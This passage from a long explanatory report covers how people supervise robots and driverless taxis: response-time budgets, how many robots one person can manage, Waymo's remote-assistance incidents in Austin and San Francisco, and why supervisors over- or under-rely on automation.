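| Recovery time after an alert | – | 14.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Workload, from 0 to 100 | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The robot explored 14% more with the learned policy than with the fixed rule, and 19% more than with no alerts. Both differences were significant, and workload was also significantly lower with the learned policy than under either alternative. Trust and recovery time did not differ significantly, and people rated the two kinds of alert about equally useful.

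The results for area and workload are the strongest. Neither the drop in alerts (*p* = 0.042) nor the rise in their success rate (*p* = 0.048) would remain significant after a strict correction for the eight measures in the comparison.

The learned policy's higher success rate may partly reflect the longer gaps between its alerts. An alert counted as successful if the person stepped in and the robot made progress before the next alert or the end of the session. The learned policy's alerts came about 56 seconds apart on average, compared with 35 seconds for the fixed rule, so the robot had more time to make progress. Multiplying the averages gives about eight successful alerts per session with the fixed rule and seven with the learned policy, while unsuccessful alerts fell from about nine to four. The policy seems to have spared people wasted interruptions without producing more successful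 ones. It is less clear why the robot explored so much more with the learned policy. The alerts may have come at better moments, or people may have placed better waypoints when they had fewer interruptions.

Participants said that alerts helped most when they were busy checking objects, because they didn't have to keep watching the robot. When they judged for themselves whether to step in, they mainly looked for visible signs, such as the robot stopping or returning to areas it had already covered. Jiang and colleagues think this may explain why participants trusted the fixed rule slightly more, since its alerts matched those signs. A policy that raises an alert before the robot stops, or raises none while the robot stands still, can look wrong to a novice even when it is right.

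The trial covered one exploration task at one site, and the researchers could not tell from their records which kinds of failure the alerts helped with. On the real robot, they tested only two conditions, the fixed rule and no alerts, so it is unknown whether the simpler learned methods would have done as well there. Experienced operators may gain less from alerts, since they already tend to know when a robot will recover by itself.

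The benefit came from choosing when to interrupt, and the experiment did not test whether showing people a risk figure would help. The policy's rewards are based only on explored ground, so dangers such as a fall would need their own penalties or a separate alarm.

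## How quickly can a supervisor respond, and to how many robots?

A supervisor already watching a robot might send it a command in three or four seconds, but one busy with another task may need about half a minute. The robot has to handle any danger that develops faster than the supervisor can respond, usually by slowing down or stopping before it asks for help. When one person supervises several robots, a robot may also have to wait its turn, so the person can manage fewer robots than simply dividing their time among them suggests.

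### A time budget for one response

A response has seven stages. The robot detects the problem and transmits an alert with a picture. The supervisor notices the alert, understands the problem and decides what to do. The command then travels back to the robot, which carries it out. The time budget below combines results from different people and machines, so it is only a rough guide.

| Stage | Supervisor already watching | Supervisor busy with another task |
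|---|---|---|
| Robot detects the problem | 0 s (assumed) | 10 s |
| Alert and picture arrive | 0.1 s (assumed) | 1 s |
| Supervisor notices | 0 s (assumed) | 5 s |
| Supervisor understands and decides | 3 s | 13 s |
| Command arrives and robot starts to respond | 0.2 s (assumed) | 0.75 s |
| Total | about 3 s | about 30 s |

The ten-second detection time comes from the trial with the Spot robot, in which a fixed rule raised an alert after that long without the robot covering new ground. The one-second transmission time is the gap between Team MARBLE's video frames. The other sourced figures come from research on road vehicles.

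In the Spot trial, where people also had a second task, the robot recovered an average of 11 to 14 seconds after an alert. The budget of about 20 seconds from the alert for the busy supervisor may therefore be too long when the problem is familiar and a waypoint is enough to solve it. The budget ends when the robot starts to respond, so it is too short when the solution itself takes time. Team MARBLE's supervisor, for example, drove for an average of 217 seconds per takeover.

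### How long it takes to grasp the scene

The supervisor's thinking takes up the largest share of the time budget. In Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), experienced drivers with little monitoring experience watched simulated self-driving cars on control-room screens and decided whether a standby driver should step in. They took 13 seconds on average to respond. If about half of responses take longer than that, a supervisor will respond too late about half the time when a danger allows only 13 seconds.

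These people were watching the cars before anything went wrong. A supervisor who turns to a robot after several minutes away also has to work out where it is and what it was trying to do. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, a UK report on automated cars, puts drivers' response time at 3 to 20 seconds when the car asks them to take over. Those drivers sit in the car and can look around. Remote operators are likely to need longer, according to an article described by Royal Holloway (2021).

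Distraction adds to the delay. Newcastle University's *Distractions significantly delay remote drivers’ reaction time* (2024) reports a test with a real driverless goods vehicle and a remote driving station. When the vehicle needed them, remote drivers who had been reading reacted 5.3 seconds later on average than attentive drivers, and took 4.2 seconds longer to decide what to do. The two delays may overlap, so the budget includes only the 5.3-second reaction delay.

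### What transmission delay does

Half a second of delay is a small part of a 30-second response, but it matters a great deal when someone is steering. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), ten volunteers used a joystick to drive a simulated robot along a route. The researchers delayed the commands by zero to 500 milliseconds, in steps of 100. As the delay grew, people drove more slowly and strayed further from the route. Both speed and accuracy first worsened significantly from one step to the next between 200 and 300 milliseconds.

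Chen and colleagues suggest 400 milliseconds as the longest acceptable delay, partly because speed did not fall significantly between 400 and 500. That limit looks too high, because driving was already worse at 300 milliseconds. The study tested ten people, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the decline had stopped. The confidence interval for the drop in speed between 400 and 500 overlaps most of the interval for the drop between 200 and 300.

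Even on a fast network, remote commands are delayed because the vehicle itself takes time to react. In a test with a real car, *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) found that steering commands could take up to 750 milliseconds to take effect, including both network and steering delays. The researchers considered the car safe to drive remotely below 20 km/h. At 20 km/h, a car travels about four metres in 750 milliseconds. Senator Markey's office warns in a 2026 report on robotaxis that distance between the operator and the vehicle can add further delay.

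When the link is slow, placing a waypoint is often better than steering by video, even for a supervisor who drives well. Steering involves a delay with every correction, while a waypoint involves only one because the robot then makes the corrections using its own sensors.

### What the robot must handle alone

The two totals in the budget can be set against dangers that develop at different speeds.

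| Time until harm | Example | Already watching (3 s) | Busy (30 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | A foot slips at the edge of a shaft | Too late | Too late |
| 10 seconds | A robot walks at 1 m/s towards a drop 10 metres away | Can press stop | Too late |
| 5 minutes | A drone's battery runs low | Can plan a way back | Can plan a way back |

A remote supervisor cannot help with a danger that is one second away. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left the lane, but even a driver inside the car needs about 2.7 seconds on average to react. A robot therefore has to catch its balance, brake or steer away by itself, and the supervisor can only deal with the aftermath.

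The ten-second danger is easier to misjudge, because a supervisor who happens to be looking can prevent it. A supervisor with a second task will be too late even if the robot detects the drop immediately, because the remaining stages still take about 20 seconds. A designer who tests the system with an attentive person may therefore wrongly conclude that human oversight covers the risk. The robot should stop first and then ask the supervisor, because once it has stopped safely in front of a drop, it can wait several minutes for an answer.

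A car at 50 km/h covers about 46 metres during the three-second response and more than 400 metres during the 30-second one. *Introducing ROADS* cites Cummings and colleagues, who concluded that it would be unsafe to ask a remote operator to take over within seconds at high speed. Remote takeover is more realistic when the vehicle is moving at less than 10 mph or has already pulled over.

Stopping can be dangerous too. In the simulated roadworks in *Introducing ROADS*, other traffic could not legally overtake, so a car that waited too long for instructions caused a jam in its lane. On a real motorway, drivers approaching from behind might not expect a stationary car. A drone that hovers while waiting uses up its battery, and a ground robot may slide if it stops on loose stones. In a tunnel, a robot that stops beyond radio range can't receive help, and one that stops in a narrow passage may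 trap the robots behind it.

In these places the robot needs a better fallback than stopping where it is, such as backing up to level ground where it has a radio signal. It has to start early enough to get there. A drone with just enough battery left to get home should turn back without waiting for an answer.

### Deciding against the clock

A supervisor who rushes to answer in time may answer badly. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using the automated adviser and vehicle-choice task described earlier. When people had 12 seconds for each mission instead of 25, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload.

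Seeing more of the adviser's reasoning made people more accurate, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline. In the 2024 experiment, which used a similar task and a 25-second limit, correct decisions took about 11 or 12 seconds on average. A 12-second limit would have cut off many of the slower decisions, probably those where people were still checking. Reasons seem worth showing even when time is short, but designers can't count on them to make a rushed decision as good as an unhurried one. Tatasciore and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing the reasoning also did not make up for the demands of a second task.

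People can also cope with a deadline by relying on the machine. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), 129 people in the United States looked at pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether each pair showed the same person. They then saw the answer from a simulated face-recognition system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own answer.

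The system's answers improved accuracy most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. This may be partly because hurried people had more mistakes to correct. But people with the system's help still did worse on average than the system alone, and its wrong answers made them less accurate at every viewing time. The faces had disappeared by the time the answer came up, so nobody could look again. A supervisor has much the same problem if a recommendation arrives after the robot's camera has turned away, unless it comes with a saved picture.

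The experiment is less informative about how people handle the system's errors, because each person saw only two wrong answers at each viewing time. Hua and colleagues also describe earlier research in which a highly reliable aid offset the effect of time pressure on searching medical images, although people searched the images less. For a supervisor, relying on the robot's advice and checking less is worthwhile only while that advice is nearly always right.

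### Neglect time and interaction time

When robots work well for long stretches, one person can look after several. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, estimate the limit from two quantities. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot keeps performing acceptably without human attention. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the person must then spend on it to bring it back to its best performance. The largest number of identical, independent robots that one person can manage is:

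*N* = 1 + *NT* / *IT*

If each robot runs alone for eight minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one supervisor can handle 1 + 8/1, or nine, robots. While one robot runs alone, the supervisor can spend one minute on each of the other eight, then return to the first just as it needs help again.

Neither quantity is fixed. A supervisor with higher standards has to return to a robot sooner, which shortens neglect time. Neglect time also depends on the kind of command. Crandall and colleagues had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes while distracting them with arithmetic problems and a second robot. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with a list of waypoints was still working at about 40% of its capacity. A robot told only what to do at the next junction, or steered with a joystick, had almost stopped making progress.

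A more independent robot can perform worse, though. When eight students guided a real robot through a condemned building, it reached a higher level of performance with junction-by-junction instructions than with waypoints, partly because errors in its position estimate misplaced the waypoints. But its performance fell faster with junction-by-junction instructions when the student turned away.

Crandall and colleagues then used measurements from single robots to predict how fast 24 other people would find targets with teams of three. The predictions were mostly close. In complex mazes with junction-by-junction instructions, though, people finished much sooner than predicted. They spread the robots out, waited for a target to appear near one of them, and ignored the rest. This worked because any robot could collect any target, whereas the formula assumes that each robot has its own job and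 that neglecting it does harm.

### Why nine is too many

The limit of nine robots leaves the supervisor no spare time and assumes that they switch between robots instantly and that each robot needs help exactly on schedule.

Suppose the supervisor needs 20 seconds to work out what has happened to a robot before the minute of useful help can begin, so each visit takes 80 seconds. The full cycle of running and help still lasts nine minutes, or 540 seconds, if the robot is to stay above its acceptable level. The supervisor can fit only six visits into that time, and can therefore look after six robots instead of nine.

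Robots run into trouble at irregular times, so some must wait for help even when the supervisor has enough time overall. A standard queueing calculation shows how much waiting to expect if robots run for an average of eight minutes before needing an average of one minute of help, both times vary randomly, and switching between robots takes no time.

| Robots | Share of time the supervisor is busy | Calls that have to wait | Average wait over all calls |
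|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 22% | 15 seconds |
| 5 | 52% | 43% | 36 seconds |
| 7 | 69% | 61% | 67 seconds |
| 9 | 83% | 76% | 113 seconds |

With five robots, the supervisor is free almost half the time, yet more than four calls in ten arrive while they are helping another robot. If switching to each robot takes another 20 seconds, the average wait rises from 36 seconds to 65. A delivery robot stopped on a wide pavement can easily wait a minute, but a drone with little battery left may not be able to.

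The calculation also assumes that robots run into trouble independently, but fog, heavy rain or a failed radio relay can affect the whole team at once. If nine robots call for help at the same time and each needs a minute of the supervisor's attention, the last one waits eight minutes, even if the supervisor was idle before the calls.

In *Introducing ROADS*, 23 people with no experience of remote control had 120 seconds to guide between one and four simulated cars through roadworks, with all the requests for help arriving at once. With more cars, people missed more requests and left each car waiting longer. Their average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four, on a 20-point scale.

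The way people gave instructions made a large difference to how long cars waited. Waits were shortest when people chose from paths the software suggested, and longest when they had to draw the path. At the starting zoom level, guiding one car through took at least three inputs with suggested paths, seven with waypoints and ten with drawn paths. In the formula, fewer inputs mean a shorter interaction time. Cutting that time from one minute to 30 seconds would raise the limit from nine robots to 17, the same gain as doubling the time each robot can run alone. But the experiment left out network delay, and suggested paths help only when the software can find a usable one.

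There is a limit to how many robots a person can watch, even if someone else solves the problems. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, the paper behind the Coventry figures, tested 24 people who monitored between three and nine simulated cars. It reports that earlier estimates of how many vehicles or robots one person can supervise varied from two to 12, partly because most studies mixed monitoring with direct interaction.

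In a simulation with 24 people, participants did best with about five cars and held steady up to seven, but did considerably worse with nine. With only three, some stepped in too often, perhaps because they had too little to do. Coventry University concludes that one person can safely monitor up to five. A simulation this small can show where performance drops, but not how often people would miss a rare, serious failure. People who also have to fix the problems would probably manage fewer cars, unless the cars reliably call for help and nobody has to watch them in between.

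### What ranking by urgency can recover

A display can list robots by how soon they need help. Suppose three robots need help at the same time, and each takes one minute to help. Robot A will fail unless the supervisor finishes helping it within one minute, B within two and C within three. Helping them in the order A, B, C saves all three, while the order C, A, B saves only C.

The list can also shorten the search for the robot in trouble. If it cuts switching from 20 seconds to 10 in the earlier example, each visit takes 70 seconds and the supervisor can manage seven robots instead of six. The supervisor still needs the remaining 10 seconds to understand the scene, which a ranking doesn't make easier.

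However, supervisors may not look at such a list. Eye tracking in *Introducing ROADS* showed that people paid very little attention to the panel of waiting requests. One participant wanted the main view to switch automatically to the most urgent car after a short warning. The study did not test this idea, which could save time but could also interrupt someone halfway through a command to another car.

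Ranking the robots does not give the supervisor more time. If A, B and C will all fail within a minute, the supervisor can save only one, so the display should put the robot whose failure would cause the greatest loss at the top. The order also depends on the robots' estimates of how long they have left. If C reports three minutes but has only one, a supervisor who follows the list will reach it too late.

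Stopping some of the robots, as one search-robot operator recommended, helps more. If B and C can stop safely, the supervisor can still save all three, even when none could have kept moving for more than a minute. A robot's place on the list should therefore reflect both how soon it will fail if it keeps moving and how long it can last once stopped.

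## What has robotaxi remote assistance shown?

In ordinary conditions, about 70 remote staff have been enough to support some 3,000 driverless taxis run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. In Austin, however, a remote worker's wrong answer sent a stopped car past a school bus, and in San Francisco a power cut led to more requests than the staff could handle. No company has published how often its cars request help, so outsiders can't tell how typical either incident was.

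Waymo's remote staff, whom it calls agents, answer questions from the cars instead of watching them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a pool, and a free agent with the right certification answers. The car can reject the answer. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey (2026), one of seven company replies to an inquiry, Waymo says that the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds" and that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent replies. This is how one agent can cover more than 40 cars, while people in simulations could watch only five to seven.

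### One wrong answer in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus.

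A Waymo robotaxi sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hit.

The car was already in a safe position when it sent the question, so a wrong "yes" would have kept it waiting a little longer, whereas the wrong "no" let it pass a bus that was loading children. If passing a loading bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason, an agent should answer "no" only when the chance that the bus is loading is below about one in 1,000. An agent who thinks the bus is "probably not" loading should therefore answer "yes".

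The question does little to encourage this. It is worded as a factual question about the bus, as in a harmless labelling job, with no warning that answering "no" will send the car forward. It also combines two questions, because "no" could mean that the vehicle is not a school bus or that it is one with its signals off.

The car's own estimate ought to count as well. Imagine 1,000 stops at which the software puts the chance of a loading school bus at 90%, and suppose the estimate is calibrated. If agents are right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated to the car's, this is what happens:

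| | Agent answers "yes" | Agent answers "no" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus is loading | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Bus is not loading | 1 | 99 | 100 |

Nine of the 108 "no" answers, or about 8%, are wrong. So a single "no", even from a very reliable agent, should not be enough to release a car that had calculated a fairly high probability that it stopped for a good reason. If a second agent independently agreed, the chance that the bus was loading would fall to just under 0.1%. But two agents looking at the same poor picture may well make the same mistake, and second opinions take staff time.

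An easier change would be to ask about the action, for example "Stopped for a possible school bus. Is it safe to drive on?" The car could wait by default, and the agent could have a "can't tell" button. This wording is untested, but with it the agent would at least know how the answer affects the car.

Training and scoring could also affect how agents treat the two mistakes. Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time, and takes them off live work for retraining after mistakes. Waymo does not say in its letter whether a wrong "no" counts for more than a wrong "yes". If the two count equally, agents have little reason to favour the safer answer.

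### Why the car did not reject the answer

All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance.

The assurance seems more plausible for some kinds of advice than for others. In Waymo's example, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it. The car could check that advice against its own sensors. In Austin, the car asked about something its software had not settled, so it had less to check the answer against. A car can avoid hitting an object it detects and still accept a wrong account of what the object means, so the agent may be the last safeguard on questions of meaning.

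The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its account omits what the agent saw, how old the picture was, how long the answer took, and whether the screen showed any estimate from the car. One guess is that a still picture caught the strobing lights between flashes, although the stop arms should have been visible. Another is that the agent saw other cars driving past and concluded that the bus was not loading.

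Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay to its US centres is about 150 milliseconds, far shorter than the time a bus takes to load, so only a delay much longer than normal could explain the answer. The agent could also have had outdated information because they opened the request late or relied on an early picture.

### School-bus violations with other causes

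The Austin answer does not explain Waymo's wider trouble with school buses. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the school district had recorded 24 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles.

Waymo found that a software defect sometimes made its cars set off too early after stopping for a school bus, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The report connects the defect with features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles. Waymo had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, so the January incident happened after the fix.

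On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The query will examine whether the update was an adequate fix and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* puts the number of vehicles involved at 2,895 and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March 2026.

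NHTSA's description of the query does not mention remote staff. Until NHTSA identifies the causes, there is no basis for blaming the other incidents on wrong answers from remote staff, since the software alone may have caused them.

### When a whole city asks at once

A power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on Saturday 20 December 2025. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and late answers added to the congestion.

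Officials at a San Francisco hearing heard that Waymo cars had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, according to the SFCTA, the city's transportation authority. The surge also delayed answers on Waymo's phone line for emergency services, so the people trying to move the stuck cars had trouble reaching the company.

In its letter, written two months after the blackout, Waymo reported about 70 agents on duty at any time and more than 3,000 cars. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, and each request occupies an agent for 30 seconds, the requests create 25 hours of work every hour, enough to occupy 25 agents. At three requests an hour from each car, the work would require roughly 75 agents, more than Waymo has on duty.

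| Requests per car per hour | Requests per hour | Agents fully occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 25 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 50 |
| 2.8 | 8,400 | 70 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 100 |

If each car makes one request an hour, most of the 70 agents are free. If each makes four, the agents can answer only 8,400 of the 12,000 requests, so 3,600 are still waiting after an hour. A new request would then wait about 26 minutes.

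The blackout hit only one city, but a local surge can have the same effect as a fleet-wide one. If a third of the cars request help eight times an hour and the rest request it once, the fleet needs about 83 agents. In practice, some cars would resolve their own requests and leave the queue. But agents can answer only the types of request they are certified for, so some of the 70 may not have been able to help.

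The fleet has also grown. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a November 2026 recall that covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. If each car made one request per hour, the fleet would occupy 37 agents. If Waymo still had only 70 agents on duty, they would reach their limit at 1.9 requests per car per hour instead of 2.8. Waymo says its cars need less help per mile over time and that it adjusts its staffing, so its actual spare capacity could have risen or fallen.

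Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. These two kinds of failure are hard to separate, because the software determines when a car requests help. Waymo explains in its letter that a car may request more context even when it can confidently proceed. On a normal day, this precaution has little downside. During the blackout, each optional request delayed the response to another car that might have been blocking a junction.

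A car's threshold for requesting help should therefore depend on how busy the staff are. If it can safely treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, it should do so without confirmation when the queue is long. If it can't, it should avoid the junction or park before reaching it. An agent could also confirm once that the power is out in a district, instead of answering the same question for each car. Similarly, Waymo is updating its cars to give them more information about regional power cuts, according to Smart Cities Dive. During the blackout, the company instructed its cars to pull over and park so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

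Zoox, another robotaxi company, describes a different protection in its letter. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and can offer fewer rides, bring in more people or transfer requests to another centre. Offering fewer rides reduces future requests for help, but it doesn't help cars that are already stuck in traffic.

Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and technology, notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. An agent who helps one car and then moves on to a car elsewhere can't easily see which cars are blocking others. During a jam, a map of the whole junction may be more useful than the view from any one car.

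### Advice or remote control

Waymo's agents can answer questions and suggest paths, but they can't steer. The closest they come is a tool for moving a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder. It lets a specially trained agent tell the car to creep forward at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

Tesla gives its remote staff more control. Besides offering advice, they can change the car's path and move it a short distance forward or backward. As a last resort, they can drive it. They can take over only if the car allows access and is moving at 2 mph or less, and they can't drive it faster than 10 mph.

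| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual help | Answers and suggested paths | Advice, changed paths and short nudges |
| Driving by remote staff | None, apart from the shoulder tool | Last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Main exposure to human error | The car accepts a wrong answer | The same, plus mistakes in steering and braking |
| If advice can't free the car | Someone may have to collect it | Remote staff may be able to drive it clear |

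Remote driving could help clear disabled driverless cars when remote advice isn't enough. At the San Francisco hearing, officials and Waymo agreed that the city relies too much on emergency crews to remove these cars. Tesla says that remote driving can avoid the wait for such a crew or for its own field staff.

Delay makes remote driving risky. In 300 milliseconds, a car at 10 mph travels about 1.3 metres, enough to hit a nearby pole or pedestrian, while a car at 2 mph travels about 27 centimetres. The speed limit therefore reduces the danger of a slow link, but Tesla has not disclosed its delays, so outsiders cannot calculate how much room its remote drivers need. Spending five minutes driving one car out of trouble would also use as much staff time as ten 30-second answers, so remote driving would not have cleared the blackout's backlog.

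Neither company has published results that show which design is safer. Limiting staff to advice prevents remote steering errors, but a one-word answer can still lead the car to move, as it did in Austin.

Both designs leave emergencies to the car. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica in which a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student who had stepped out from between cars. She reported minor injuries. An agent in Novi helped only after the impact, by calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

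### What the companies disclosed

Senator Markey wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox on 3 February 2026. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its agents work in the Philippines (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to Waymo's letter, about half work there. The agents there hold local driving licences and train on US road rules, while a US team handles collisions and other complex events.

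The replies, with further answers to Markey's staff, give some idea of working conditions and delays:

| Company | One-way delay | Working pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Shifts under 8 hours, with a 10-minute break every 75 minutes |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not disclosed |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not disclosed |
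| Tesla | Not disclosed | About 7.5 hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | Shifts of about 9 hours |
| Zoox | At worst 333 ms | Regular breaks, length not disclosed |

Markey's office treats the variation in delays as a serious concern. This variation matters for steering, but for advice to a stopped car, the agent's own response time matters far more. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, which can be low even if answers are very late during a blackout.

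Aurora says in its letter that its trucks must remain safe if no remote assistant answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. This is a sensible test of remote assistance because a company that meets it does not depend on a person to prevent a crash, though its vehicles can still cause a traffic jam.

None of the seven companies disclosed how often staff step in. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and argued that the raw number of requests is not material to judging its cars. May Mobility said the figures are not comparable between companies and could mislead. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests that its cars got better at passing obstacles, but without totals we can't tell whether they need less help overall.

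The number of requests for remote assistance matters because even a low error rate can produce regular mistakes. If 3,000 cars each received one answer an hour and one answer in 1,000 was wrong, staff would make three mistakes an hour, though most might only delay a car. As the companies say, raw counts could mislead, because a check for a dirty seat is much less serious than a question about a school bus. To judge the danger, outsiders would need to know how many answers let a car proceed, what share of those were wrong, and the slowest response times as well as the average.

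The companies disclosed even less about incidents. Motional said that remote assistance had not contributed to any crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility withheld the information as confidential, and Tesla did not answer the question. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, but such reports might never include a case like Austin's, which involved no crash.

### Rules for remote staff

As of March 2026, Markey's office had found no federal standards for remote assistance, such as limits on delay or required qualifications. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, had already called for regulation after the blackout.

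Some companies' remote assistance is subject to specific regulatory conditions. Zoox says its training meets section 227.38(f) of California's motor vehicle rules. It also operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. Nuro says California's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews its remote assistants based in the state and adds them to Nuro's permits.

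Aurora and Waymo voluntarily follow a 2023 industry guide to remote assistance. The guide covers training and responses to requests, and it leaves the driving to the vehicle. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD visited a Waymo centre, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme against the guide and confirmed that it complied. Waymo's summary of the audit does not include an error rate for the remote agents' answers.

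## Why do supervisors rely on robots too much or too little, and can design correct it?

Over-reliance often begins as a sensible way to save effort. A supervisor who has checked a robot's route 50 times and never found a mistake will probably check the next one less carefully. Under-reliance tends to follow a failure the supervisor saw, or to come from a belief that driving by hand would be safer. Design can reduce both errors by giving people better evidence about the decision they are making, but simpler remedies, such as feedback after each decision, have shown little benefit so far.

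### Where the two errors come from

Gegoff and colleagues found that people who could see an adviser's reasoning caught a smaller share of its errors when it was more reliable. Those errors were so rare that this meant roughly one extra mistake per person. People also made correct decisions about three seconds faster with the more reliable adviser, which would save nearly six minutes over 120 missions. Some theorists consider it rational to check a reliable machine less, and that may have been true here, depending on how much harm the extra mistake would do.

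A recommendation can also narrow what people look at. If the robot recommends the left side of a debris heap, the supervisor may look for signs that the left is passable and never examine the right. Psychologists call this anchoring, because the judgement stays close to the first answer offered. Tatasciore and colleagues cite research in which people accepted automated advice even though they had evidence against it.

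Supervisors' driving skills can also decline from lack of practice, but too slowly for an afternoon's experiment to measure. Experienced supervisors already seem to drive by hand very little. As robots improve, supervisors will drive even less often, and mostly in the hardest places. They may then be right to leave more to the robot, because their own driving has got worse.

Under-reliance often has a visible cause, such as a robot failure. In an online summary of their navigation study, *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) report a significant loss of trust after a single robot failure. One person interviewed for *Underground mine rescue robotic systems* would not accept even a 1% failure rate. Mine rescuers have some reason to be wary, since a robot at the 2006 Sago Mine disaster lost power within its first 40 feet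 after its tether got tangled. But a robot that fails 1% of the time may still be the better choice if the alternative is sending a person into the mine.

Distrust can also spread from a faulty function to others. Lewis, Sycara and Walker, in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe research in which a fault made people distrust other functions of the same subsystem, but not functions of independent subsystems. A supervisor who has seen a robot misjudge a gap might therefore doubt its estimate of a slope as well. That doubt is reasonable if both estimates come from the same dirty laser scanner, but not if they come from different sensors.

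Some people prefer their own control. In one experiment that Lewis and colleagues review, only the difference between people's trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves predicted whether they used it. Later research with more advanced automation did not find this pattern. *Understanding Is Key* describes a simulated pasteurisation plant whose operators turned to unreliable automation when they could no longer manage by hand. The same supervisor might therefore take over too often when there is little to do and too rarely when busy.

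### What a trust rating measures

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does. The search experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why a designer needs to measure both. These results come from people whose robot had a faulty camera:

| Robot's report | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Verdicts followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.3 | 74% | 72% |
| Verdict and three sensor readings | 6.1 | 82% | 87% |
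| Verdict and confidence | 6.2 | 85% | 92% |

Trust and correct decisions both rose significantly when the robot gave more than a verdict. The share of verdicts that people followed did not change significantly, so their decisions probably improved mainly because they were better at choosing which verdicts to follow. Measuring only trust and the share followed would not have shown this.

The trust ratings also did not distinguish the faulty robot from a perfect one. People rated a robot with a broken camera 6.2 when it reported its confidence, while people with a perfect robot that gave only verdicts rated it 6.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra information made the faulty robot more useful, and so more deserving of trust, which seems fair.

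A project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes experiments in which people trusted a robot more when they had less situation awareness. A designer could therefore raise trust by making the display worse. Status feedback also raised trust, but it increased workload. *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012) reports that trust depended more on people's own actions than on the robot's performance, so a low trust rating may partly reflect an operator's disappointment with their own driving.

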